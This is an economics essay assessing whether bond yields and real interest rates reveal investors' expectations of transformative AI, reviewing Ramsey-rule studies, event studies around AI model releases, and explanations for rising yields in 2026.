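The Ramsey rule is about the growth people expect, so Chow and colleagues tested it with surveys from Consensus Economics, which collects professional forecasters' ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. They compared the growth forecasts with ten-year real interest rates. For 14 countries, including the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, they took real rates from inflation-linked bonds. For a larger group, they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of default risk.

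They then fitted the equation

change in real rate = α + β × change in expected growth + error

The table gives estimates of β, the number of points by which the real rate rises when expected growth rises by one point. If growth forecasts change for reasons unrelated to interest rates, β is an estimate of 1/σ in the Ramsey rule.

| Time between the two forecasts | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth |
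|---|---|---|---|---|
| One survey to the next | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

All twelve estimates are positive, and eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level. Their average is 0.53, which would put σ at about 1.9, near the top of the usual range. Chow and colleagues put little trust in the exact figure, which is wise because the estimates vary widely. Random errors in the survey forecasts would also pull β toward zero, so its true value could be higher.

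In these regressions, expected growth explains only 1% to 10% of the variation in real rates. Christensen and Rudebusch list several other forces that economists think pushed rates down before the pandemic, including aging populations, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving in emerging economies.

Chow and colleagues also compared the levels of rates and forecasts and again found a positive β, about 0.6 with inflation-linked bonds and 0.2 with ordinary ones. But the fitted lines put the real rate at about −2% when expected growth is zero, whereas under the Ramsey rule it should equal ρ, a small positive number. Chow and colleagues prefer the regressions on changes because they think their adjustments for default risk make the levels imprecise.

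A positive β doesn't prove that growth forecasts move interest rates, since a surge in investment, for instance, could raise both. Chow and colleagues planned to address this problem with patents. News of valuable inventions should raise growth forecasts, and it has no other obvious way of affecting bond yields. In the November 2023 paper, the section on this test contains only a description of the idea and the words "In progress". *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), a later version, still claims in its abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term rates. The abstract bases this claim on cross-country data and doesn't mention patents.

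Chow and colleagues also plotted real yields in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada against growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. On their fitted line, an extra percentage point of yield goes with roughly an extra point of annual growth. From the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, the line predicts growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and from the British rate of −0.2% it predicts 0.7%.

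The plot looks more convincing than it is because the periods overlap. For example, 2000 to 2009 and 2001 to 2010 have nine years in common. At the ten-year horizon, the four countries supply about 80 points but only about ten separate decades, and even those aren't independent, because the four economies tend to boom and slump together. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this. They also compared yields with growth in 39 countries since 1954, without adjusting either for inflation, and again found a positive relationship. That is much weaker evidence, since high inflation raises both numbers regardless of real growth.

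Real rates also rose during the American productivity boom of the 1990s, as the economics writer Matthew Klein points out. That fits the theory, but it is a single example.

### Longer records and weaker links

Inflation-linked bonds go back less than 40 years in most countries. Studies that use longer records give the Ramsey rule less support. Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, collected short-term interest rates for 17 countries, starting as early as 1800, and compared long averages of real rates with those of growth. They found a modest positive link in some samples but not in others. They concluded that financial regulation, bubbles and other forces had mostly obscured the effect of growth.

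Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2017) studied real interest rates in 19 countries since 1870 in *Why so low for so long?*. They found some of the relationships that theory predicts, notably with demographics, in the most recent 30 years, but not over the full period. Real rates shifted more clearly when countries changed their monetary system, for example by leaving the gold standard. The published version, *A Long-Term View of Real Interest Rates* (2022), keeps the main result, but its abstract omits monetary systems and instead cites the influence of interest rates in financially dominant countries. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019) found no positive link between productivity growth and safe real rates in the United States.

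All of these studies estimate expected inflation from past inflation. The simplest version is

expected inflation next year = c + φ × inflation this year

where c and φ come from earlier data. Chow and colleagues object that people also look ahead. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7% and falling fast. A rule that simply projected the past forward would have predicted 3.7% again, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. For a bond yielding 4.5%, the real rate is 0.8% by the first number and 1.8% by the second. An error of a full point is about as large as the growth differences these studies are trying to detect.

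The objection is weaker against Hamilton and colleagues. They let c and φ change over time, because one year's inflation predicted the next year's poorly in the nineteenth century and much better after the First World War. Their quarterly inflation forecasts for the United States have a correlation of 0.95 with the inflation that followed.

Hamilton and colleagues use short-term rates, which central banks largely control, and this is probably a bigger problem. When a central bank raises rates to cool the economy, high real rates come before low growth, the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts. The effect should fade over a decade or more as prices and wages adjust. Averaging over many years removes some of this effect, but the long records also include two world wars, when real rates in almost every country were strongly negative.

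Data on government borrowing compiled by the economic historian Paul Schmelzing show real rates falling slowly since 1311. In 2024 Kenneth Rogoff and colleagues used long-term rates from this research and found that growth explained the decline poorly. This is a problem for the Ramsey rule, which links faster growth to higher rates, because growth rose during the industrial revolution while rates kept drifting down. Chow and colleagues suspect that much of the decline reflects governments becoming less likely to default. Schmelzing's rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders had good reason to worry about repayment. People may also have become more patient over the centuries.

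The best measurements and the results most favorable to the theory both come from the past few decades. Better measurement can't fully explain those results, because Borio and colleagues also find more support for the theory in this period, even with the kind of inflation estimate that Chow and colleagues reject. Another possible explanation is that rates and growth might have drifted down together. The regressions on changes count against this, because a shared downward trend wouldn't make real rates rise in the particular years when forecasters became more optimistic.

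Monetary policy may still have played a part. Sebastian Hillenbrand found that nearly all the fall in long-term US yields before the pandemic occurred during three-day periods around Federal Reserve meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch found the same pattern in inflation-linked Treasury bonds (TIPS). From July 1997 to the end of 2019, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by an average of 0.67 basis points a day during those periods, or about 3.7 percentage points in total, and hardly changed on other days. Hillenbrand thinks investors were learning about the long-run level of rates from the Fed, in which case slower growth could still have been an underlying cause. The pattern did not hold after 2020, when yields rose on other days and fell slightly around the meetings.

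### Shorter lives and lower saving

The extinction half of the argument depends on people saving less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues found several studies of this, including one in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment reached different places at different times. Longer life expectancy led people there to save more and spend more on education. But the treatment also made people healthier, so they may have saved more partly because they could work more.

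Another experiment in Malawi avoided this problem by changing only what people believed. Researchers gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and they then invested more in farming and livestock. In the United States, people who are pessimistic about their survival also save less, even after researchers allow for attitude to risk, cognitive ability and social background.

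Studies of education give some idea of the size of the effect. When deaths in childbirth fell suddenly in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, each additional year of life expectancy increased years of schooling by about 3%. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

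These results support the assumption about behavior, but we can't use them to estimate how far interest rates would rise. A few thousand farmers in Malawi don't affect the price of government bonds, and individual choices are a poor guide to whole economies. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which people discount the future by about 33% a year on average, while models of the whole economy typically use about 5%.

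### One's own death and everyone's

People who expect to die soon may still save for their children. Growiec and Prettner's model shows how much this matters. Let d be a person's yearly risk of dying and x the yearly risk of human extinction. Someone who cares only about their own consumption gives consumption t years from now the weight

(1 − d)^t × (1 − x)^t

With d at 1% and x at 2%, this person discounts the future by about 3% a year. Adding a percentage point to either risk raises that rate by the same amount, because a selfish person doesn't care whether anyone else survives.

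Now suppose people care equally about all their descendants, and the family has a birth rate of b. The weight becomes

(1 − x)^t × [(1 + b)(1 − d)]^t

If births exactly replace deaths, the square bracket equals 1 and only extinction risk remains, so the discount rate falls from 3% to 2%. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which a child counts for less than a parent because it carries only half the parent's genes. If that halves the effect of births, the discount rate is about 2.5%. In all three cases, an extra percentage point of extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the discount rate.

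The prospect of extinction should discourage saving at least as much as the prospect of one's own death, and more for people with children. A farmer in Malawi who expects to die young still has a reason to invest in cattle, because the family can inherit them. Extinction would remove that reason. A college degree is a closer parallel to investment under the threat of extinction, because nobody can inherit it. But a student with the Huntington's gene also faces years of illness, so the 30-point drop doesn't cleanly measure how people would respond to extinction.

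The model assumes that people take the risk of extinction seriously. Growiec and Prettner think people may dismiss it as speculative because extinction has never happened, in which case the risk would affect neither saving nor interest rates.

### Fear of nuclear war

During the Cold War, many people took the threat of nuclear war seriously, and the economist Joel Slemrod studied whether it changed how much they saved. He and the political scientist Bruce Russett used a 1990 survey of 431 Americans. According to the January 2023 post by Chow and colleagues, research of this kind found that people saved less if they thought nuclear war was more likely. Their November 2023 paper reports that the 1990 survey found the opposite. That must be a mistake, because Russett and Slemrod titled their article *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

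Slemrod in 1982, and Russett and colleagues in 1994, also compared the US private saving rate with opinion polls about nuclear war and with the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe. The November 2023 paper reports positive correlations and interprets them as evidence that fear increased saving. That interpretation may come from misreading the Clock. It counts minutes to midnight, so a higher number means less danger, and a positive correlation with the Clock would mean that Americans saved more when the world seemed safer.

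Slemrod found a similar pattern across 19 rich countries in the 1980s. Saving tended to be lower in countries where more people feared a nuclear war. This is suggestive, but in a sample of 19, one or two unusual countries can easily create or hide a correlation. Countries where more people feared war may also have differed in their pensions, taxes or age structure.

Nuclear war also differs from extinction because it might leave poor survivors, which can give people a reason to save. Lower saving therefore suggests that people expected to die or to lose their savings, and only expecting to die resembles the danger from AI.

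Share prices from the Cuban missile crisis have the same limitation. David Finer (2021) used then-secret intelligence assessments to identify American companies with headquarters within reach of the missiles in Cuba, and found that the more exposed companies' shares fell further. Investors had a reason to prefer less exposed companies only if they expected some cities and a stock market to survive.

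### From half a point of growth to thirty

Chow and colleagues excluded cases where the ten-year forecast for GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, to keep extreme cases from distorting their regressions. The argument about AI concerns a rise in growth from 2% to 30%, which is 56 times that limit.

If the relationship stayed the same at that scale, the average β of 0.53 would imply a rise of about 15 percentage points in the real rate. The lowest estimate, 0.23, would imply about 6 points, and the highest, 0.99, about 28. Even the lowest would raise a real rate of 1% to about 7%, whereas no real rate in the inflation-linked data has been above 5%. So even a rough estimate of β can support the claim that a confident expectation of explosive growth would be visible in real rates. But this assumes that the relationship holds far outside the data,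 and Chow and colleagues admitted in the January 2023 post that it might not.

The industrial revolution is the obvious precedent, but it raised growth only from perhaps 0.2% a year to 2%. With β at 0.53, that would raise real rates by about one percentage point, spread over generations, and a long decline in default risk could easily hide the increase. It also seems unlikely that many savers in 1750 foresaw the rise in growth. We can therefore infer little from the fall in Schmelzing's rates about what would happen if investors today expected growth of 30%.

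The relationship could also break down if the gains from AI go to different people than past gains did. Past growth has usually raised wages, so most savers could expect to benefit when growth forecasts improved. In Maresca's 2026 model, AI raises growth while threatening wages, and worried workers buy more bonds. Chow and colleagues answered this sort of objection in the January 2023 post. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors' views weighted by wealth, so the new rich would have the most influence on interest rates even if they were a small minority. That works if the new rich can borrow freely against their future wealth, but Maresca's result depends on their not doing so. Evidence from past small changes in growth forecasts can't settle this, because most people in those economies still lived on their wages.

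There is no estimated relationship between extinction risk and interest rates to extrapolate from. The closest thing to a direct observation is an experiment with only 23 of Harold Camping's followers, who were nearly certain of the date of the apocalypse.

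## How bond yields moved when new AI models were released

No country has past data on how investors react to suddenly learning that growth might reach 30% a year. But AI companies have released new flagship models every few weeks or months since late 2022, and investors learn something from each release about how fast the technology is advancing. If they think AI could transform the economy, long-term bond yields should respond to these releases. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with an event study, which compares price movements around chosen dates with movements at other times. They found that yields fell around the releases, whereas under the Ramsey rule yields should rise if investors come to see either explosive growth or extinction as more likely.

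### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates, from ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. Andrews and Farboodi included major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers. They chose releases over events such as earnings announcements because releases are less directly about companies' finances.

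On average, Treasury yields at some maturities fell by more than ten basis points from their level thirty trading days before a model release, and stayed lower for about six weeks after it. A ten-basis-point fall raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond yielding 2% by about 3%.

Yields began to fall ten to fifteen trading days, or two to three weeks, before the release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders see new models early. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But that is too late to explain when the fall began, so traders would have to be learning from other leaks or rumors.

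More than half of the releases came in 2025, including five between January 30 and February 27, so the periods around them overlap. To deal with this, Andrews and Farboodi fitted the equation

change in yield on a given day = sum of α_j over all releases in range + error

where α_j is the typical change j trading days after a release, or before it if j is negative. A day that falls ten days after one release and three days before another gets both α₁₀ and α₋₃. Adding up the α's from the start of the window to the end gives the total change around a typical release. They used windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side. The method works fully only if every release has the same effect and the effects simply add up, which Andrews and Farboodi admit is an imperfect solution.

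### Testing whether the falls were luck

Yields move every day for many reasons, so thirty random dates would also show some average change. The permutation test measures how large that change tends to be. It replaces the real dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. If 2% of the random sets show a larger fall than the real dates, the p-value is about 4%, because the test doubles the figure to account for unusually large rises as well as falls. The test assumes that release dates within a year are effectively random.

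That assumption fails if one company's release prompts its rivals to hurry theirs. The time-shift test avoids this problem by keeping the real release dates and sliding the yield series backward or forward by up to 199 trading days. If releases matter, the fall in yields should be unusually large when the series is not shifted. This test assumes instead that daily yield changes behave the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it leaves out the releases after July 7, 2025, and uses only 22 dates.

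Andrews and Farboodi applied both tests to seven maturities of ordinary Treasury bonds and five of TIPS. With so many results, some will look significant by chance, so they also calculated a corrected p-value for each combination of test and window. The table gives these corrected p-values for all releases and for two groups of releases that they formed using AI forecasts. Economists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05 and marginally significant if below 0.10.

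| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AI forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed AI forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all 30 releases, the evidence is only moderate. One result is significant after correction and another is marginal, but both use the shorter window, and Andrews and Farboodi prefer the longer one. They also note that anyone who wants a single p-value per test should double the smaller of the two to account for trying two windows, which raises the best result's p-value from 0.039 to 0.078.

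The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), gives another reason for caution. Andrews and Farboodi expected yields to move more than usual around model releases, rising when a model impressed investors and falling when it disappointed them, or the reverse. Instead, yields moved by about the usual amount but fell more consistently. A release that was big news for the bond market would probably have moved yields more.

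### Faster and slower progress

A release can be good or bad news about AI progress, so averaging over all releases could hide a response in bond yields. To separate the two kinds, Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting site Metaculus, where people predict when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on a set of knowledge tests. The median predicted date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

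Yields fell clearly only around the first group of releases. Three of its four corrected p-values are below 0.05, and the permutation result for the 15-day window is strong even after doubling. There is no sign of an effect for the second group.

The result for the first group also holds up reasonably well to other checks. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which might have moved yields by itself, but dropping any one release makes little difference. Dropping two or three can make the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. At long maturities, the falls remain significant after Andrews and Farboodi control for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. The same is true when they draw the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

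If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, so these results are puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not actually bad. The forecast probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the bad-news releases. Even the disappointing models may therefore have made forecasters slightly more optimistic about what AI would eventually do.

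This guess is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. By fall 2023 the probability was above 95% and had little room to rise, so nearly all of the difference comes from the first few releases. A simpler possibility is that 13 releases are too few to detect a rise. Yields fell around the second group in some years and rose in others.

Andrews and Farboodi also ranked all 30 releases, without splitting them into two groups, by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. Yields tended to fall most where forecasts moved forward most. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.61 with the 15-day window, and the corrected p-value across all the bonds is 0.003. With the 30-day window that p-value is 0.441, so this pattern is also clear only over the shorter period.

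Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the first group of releases. But the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did on random dates. That is odd if these releases contained important news about AI, since Nvidia sells chips to several of the companies that released the models. Investors may have learned about Nvidia's future sales from other sources, such as announcements of new data centers.

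### Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds

Falling yields could mean that investors came to see extinction or unlimited abundance as less likely. Such a change cancels out of the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date, so Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS:

price of Treasury / price of TIPS = [(1 + TIPS yield) / (1 + Treasury yield)]^h

where h is the number of years until both bonds pay.

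Suppose a twenty-year Treasury bond yields 4.5% and a twenty-year TIPS yields 2%, which makes the ratio of the Treasury price to the TIPS price 0.616. If fear of extinction fades and both prices rise by 2%, the ratio stays at 0.616. But if the Treasury yield falls by ten basis points and the TIPS yield by only five, the ratio rises to 0.622.

Around the 30 releases, the ratio hardly changed at short maturities but rose at longer ones. The rise becomes marginally significant at nine years and more significant at longer maturities. Changed odds of extinction or abundance therefore can't fully explain the yield movements, because they would not have changed the ratio. The most natural explanation is that investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation.

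The test can't show that the odds of extinction or abundance stayed the same, and a change in how easily TIPS trade could also move the ratio. The evidence is also weakest for the most important group, the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, around which yields fell most. Expected inflation fell only at longer maturities around those releases, and the fall was marginally significant only at the longest ones. Around the other 13 releases, it fell at every maturity, often by a marginally significant amount.

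### How much beliefs would have to change

To turn the falls into changes in beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model in which everyone shares the same prospects. In that model, news about AI changes forward rates by

change in forward rate = γ × change in expected growth + change in p − (γ²/2) × n × change in variance

Here γ is risk aversion, which equals 1/σ in this model, and p is the yearly probability of either extinction or unlimited abundance. The variance measures uncertainty about the growth that AI will bring, and n is the length of the loan in years.

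A change in expected growth or in p moves all distant forward rates by the same amount, while a change in uncertainty affects longer loans more. Around the average release, rates for loans starting ten years ahead fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. The fall was about the same for loans of every length, so greater uncertainty doesn't seem to explain it. If the whole fall came from growth and γ is 2, expected annual growth dropped by 0.049 percentage points. If it all came from extreme outcomes, their yearly probability dropped by 0.098 percentage points. The fall could also have come from a mixture of the two.

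Multiplying those modest numbers by the 30 releases gives a total drop of 1.47 points in expected annual growth or of 2.93 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome.

Neither drop is easy to believe. If investors had expected growth of 1.8% a year, the figure Chow and colleagues assumed for an economy without transformative AI, a drop of 1.47 points would leave them expecting almost no growth. The yearly probability of an extreme outcome could fall by 2.93 points only if it was at least 2.93% in November 2022, which adds up to a chance of about 45% over the twenty years from the early 2030s. Investors would have had to believe this when the thirty-year real rate was only about 1.6%, and then largely stop believing it during three years of rapid AI progress.

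Part of the problem is that the totals count many days more than once. Thirty windows of 61 trading days contain 1,830 days, but the period from November 2022 to December 2025 has only about 800 trading days. An earlier version of the study, from September 2025, warned that overlapping windows make the effects hard to add up.

The model also limits the possible explanations, because its extreme outcomes are ones in which money no longer matters. Investors may also fear that AI will make them poor. With γ at 2, a unit of consumption is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, so a rise of about 0.03 percentage points in the yearly chance of such a loss would lower forward rates by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance would rise by about one point in total. That is still a lot, but it doesn't require investors to become less impressed by AI.

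### How the interpretation changed

The 2025 versions put more weight on this simple model. The July 2025 abstract suggested that AI model releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effects on growth. In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi estimated from 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 that each one lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.208 points, or expected growth by 0.208/γ points. The reductions in probability add up to 3.12 points over the 15 releases.

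Andrews had expected any effect to reflect rising hopes for growth and called the falling yields "very, very surprising", according to MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. (The article says bond prices fell, but they rose.) Farboodi suggested that investors might expect AI to displace workers and increase inequality, but stressed that the study had no specific evidence for this.

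By July 2026, the abstract of Andrews and Farboodi's paper no longer mentioned lower growth. They now treat lower growth as one of several possible explanations and give more space to models in which good news about AI lowers yields. In Maresca's 2026 model, worried workers buy bonds, and in Caballero's, the rich save more of their gains. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. They still conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because releases seem to move the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI.

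That conclusion depends on their broad definition of transformative AI. A fall of ten basis points is no evidence that investors expect growth of 30% a year. It could equally come from a belief that AI will slightly reduce inflation or threaten some jobs.

### Open and closed models

All the models in the main sample are closed, meaning the companies don't release the files needed to run them. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the event study to 47 models, 23 open and 24 closed. The open ones include models from Meta, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

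Closed and open releases had opposite effects. Fifteen trading days after a release, thirty-year Treasury yields had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points if it was closed and risen by 11 to 15 if it was open. Thirty-year TIPS yields fell by 7 to 10 basis points after closed releases and rose by 7 to 9 after open ones. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero, and the very large cumulative change in beliefs disappeared too.

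This is a serious problem for the idea that investors respond to AI progress itself, because open models use much the same technology as closed ones. Open models tend to lag behind the best closed ones, which might make their release less important news, but then we would expect a smaller fall in yields, not a rise. Björkegren also found that neither a model's performance nor its distance from the best available model explained the difference.

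One possible explanation is that open and closed AI models benefit different people. If closed models mainly enrich their owners, workers who fear for their wages may buy more bonds, as in Maresca's economic model. If open models spread the gains more widely, bond buyers can expect to be richer and have less reason to save. Björkegren also suggests that open models let many more companies invest in their own AI, and that these companies may need to borrow.

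The rise after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones. For thirty-year Treasury bonds, its p-values are between 0.04 and 0.08, and in some of Björkegren's checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The difference between open and closed releases is much clearer, with p-values below 0.01. But Björkegren divided the releases in several ways, which makes it more likely that one division will look important by chance.

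One of those divisions, by Metaculus forecasts, made no meaningful difference, although it is central to Andrews and Farboodi's results. The two findings may be compatible, because Björkegren's sample mixes open and closed models, so opposite effects could cancel. His estimates for closed models alone have the same sign as Andrews and Farboodi's but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around releases that brought forecasts forward, but the result was less statistically significant.

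### Safer government debt

All of these explanations treat Treasury bonds as safe. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that investors may instead think AI will make the US government better able to pay its debts, in which case they would accept a lower yield even if they expected faster growth.

Faster growth increases tax revenue much more than it increases spending. Higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets, while the cost of programs such as Medicare depends mostly on how many people are old. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending.

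Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more, a gain of about 4%, after allowing for the higher real interest rates that come with faster growth. If markets fully priced in the gain, nominal Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points, though a later passage in the same article puts the fall at 101. Around 17 releases from the 2025 sample, ten-year yields fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. At 70 basis points per 0.1 points of growth, a release needs to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 points to produce that fall. The total over all 17 is about a fifth of a percentage point, which is far easier to believe than a fall of 1.47 points.

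But prices in other markets don't fit this explanation as well. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, so swaps on US government debt should become cheaper when investors think the government is safer. Andrews and Farboodi found that five-year swaps on this debt mostly moved as they did on random dates, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. If the government alone had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also have widened around the releases that brought forecasts forward. It didn't, though AI might have made some companies safer at the same time.

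The evidence from default swaps isn't decisive, because they don't insure against inflation, and a government that prints its own money can let inflation reduce its debt without defaulting. Kung, Lustig and Paron expect lower inflation to account for a large part of the fall in yields. But TIPS already protect their holders against inflation, and TIPS yields fell too. On this argument, that fall has to come from a smaller term premium.

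It also relies on Congress keeping the extra revenue. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

### Shorter windows and the natural rate

Christensen and Rudebusch examined whether only the term premium changed. Their four models remove it from TIPS yields to estimate the natural rate, r*, and two also remove the liquidity premium. If AI news lowered only the term premium, the estimates of r* should stay the same.

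They used nearly the same list of releases, ending in September 2025, but counted only the changes from the day before each release to the day after. They also corrected the date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released on December 11, 2024, about seven weeks before the date Andrews and Farboodi used.

Over the 26 releases, the four estimates of r* fell by 23, 26, 27 and 35 basis points in total. No one or two releases account for most of the fall. The average daily change is significant at the 5% level for one of the four estimates, marginally significant for two and not significant for the other. The TIPS forward rate for years five to ten, which still includes the premiums, fell by about 63 basis points on the same days, so roughly half of its fall reflects lower expected real rates and the rest smaller premiums. The explanation based on government finances can account for the smaller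 premiums but not for the fall in r*.

Short windows exclude most unrelated news. Andrews and Farboodi use windows of up to 61 trading days around each release. A window that long includes at least one Federal Reserve meeting and two or three reports on jobs and inflation. They control for some of this, but Christensen and Rudebusch doubt that the controls account for everything. A three-day window, however, misses any change that happens when news leaks two weeks early, and investors may need more than a day to work out what a new model means for the economy.

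The choice greatly affects the size of the estimated effect. The three-day windows imply that r* fell by about one basis point per release, whereas Andrews and Farboodi found a fall of almost ten in distant forward rates. In their model with γ at 2, a total fall of 28 basis points, the average of the four estimates, would mean that expected growth dropped by 0.14 percentage points over almost three years. That change in expectations is plausible, but small enough to have many possible causes.

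Christensen and Rudebusch don't claim to know why yields moved. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, has argued that AI lowers inflation by letting the economy produce more, which would allow the Fed to keep interest rates lower. Investors may agree, or they may be saving more because they are unsure how AI will affect them. But neither saving rates nor surveys of professional forecasters support these explanations.

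The falls around AI releases are also small compared with the moves on other days. The four estimates of r* rose by an average of 116 basis points from their low points in 2020 and 2021 to September 2025. News about government deficits accounts for about 23 of those basis points, and the estimates fell by 23 basis points around Federal Reserve meetings. Most of the rise came on days without any of the news that Christensen and Rudebusch tracked.

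## Why real yields rose in 2026

Christensen and Rudebusch's data end in September 2025. Long-term yields rose much further over the following year, and by the summer of 2026 bankers and economists were arguing about how much of the rise came from AI.

The thirty-year Treasury yield rose from a closing low of 4.63% on February 27 to a closing high of 5.66% on October 5, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). Around October 1 it briefly reached 5.69% and the ten-year yield reached 5.34%, both the highest since 2002. By November 23 the ten-year yield had fallen to 4.92% and the thirty-year to 5.29%, according to EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.20 point over the week* (2026). By December 3 they had risen again to 5.07% and 5.42%, according to the Chinese business news service 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026).

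Real yields rose too. The thirty-year TIPS yield was 2.75% at the end of March, about 3% in mid-August and 3.31% on December 3. *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial website 金融界, reported that expected inflation contributed little to the rise in yields up to August, when breakeven inflation was steady at about 2.4%.

Yields also rose outside the United States. In August, ten-year government yields reached about 5.14% in Britain, the highest since 2008, and 3.12% in Germany, the highest since 2011. Ten-year real yields in both countries were near their highest in more than a decade, according to the Reuters analysis *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026).

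### Expected growth

Jacob Manoukian, head of US investment strategy at JPMorgan Private Bank, suggested in August that investors might be expecting AI to raise productivity. He told Reuters that this "more positive interpretation" was getting less attention than worries about inflation and debt (Yasmin 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*).

Strategists at the Dutch bank ING estimated that AI accounted for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attributed about 70% of that fifth to expected productivity growth and 25% to bonds sold by AI companies. Inflation and government deficits remained the main causes of the rise.

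The thirty-year yield rose by 1.03 percentage points from the February low to the October peak. A fifth of that is 0.21 points, and 70% of that fifth is about 0.14 points. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, investors would have raised their forecast of annual growth by the same 0.14 points. A rise from 2% growth to 30% would be 200 times as large. ING's estimate therefore supports the idea that expected growth affects yields, but the growth it implies is far from transformative.

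ING also noted that the ten-year real yield reached 4% during the dot-com boom, compared with about 2.9% in October 2026, and said the case for productivity growth was "arguably" stronger this time.

An AI scare in mid-October offered a rough test. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell below 80 cents on the dollar. On October 15 the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points and the thirty-year by 10. Two inflation reports had just been higher than expected, which would normally push yields up. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, concluded that investors were probably lowering their growth forecasts, and that the earlier rise in yields had largely reflected strong nominal GDP growth.

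The scare is good evidence that AI affects bond yields, but it doesn't show how. Yields would also fall if investors expected AI companies to borrow less, or if frightened shareholders moved their money into government bonds. Nominal GDP includes inflation, so its growth can raise nominal yields without anyone expecting to be richer.

### Borrowing to build data centers

Heavy investment can raise interest rates even if nobody expects transformative AI. Suppose savers will lend $1,000 billion a year at a real rate of 2%, and $40 billion more for each extra percentage point. Borrowers want the same $1,000 billion at 2%, and $60 billion less for each extra point. If AI companies then want to borrow another $50 billion a year, the rate has to rise to 2.5%, where savers lend $20 billion more and other borrowers borrow $30 billion less.

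Nobody in this example has changed their expectations for the economy. The AI companies only have to believe their data centers will earn more than the loans cost. A fund manager quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2026) put AI investment at $750 billion to $850 billion a year. A 10% profit on $800 billion is $80 billion a year, or about 0.25% of US GDP, which an economy growing at 2% could easily provide.

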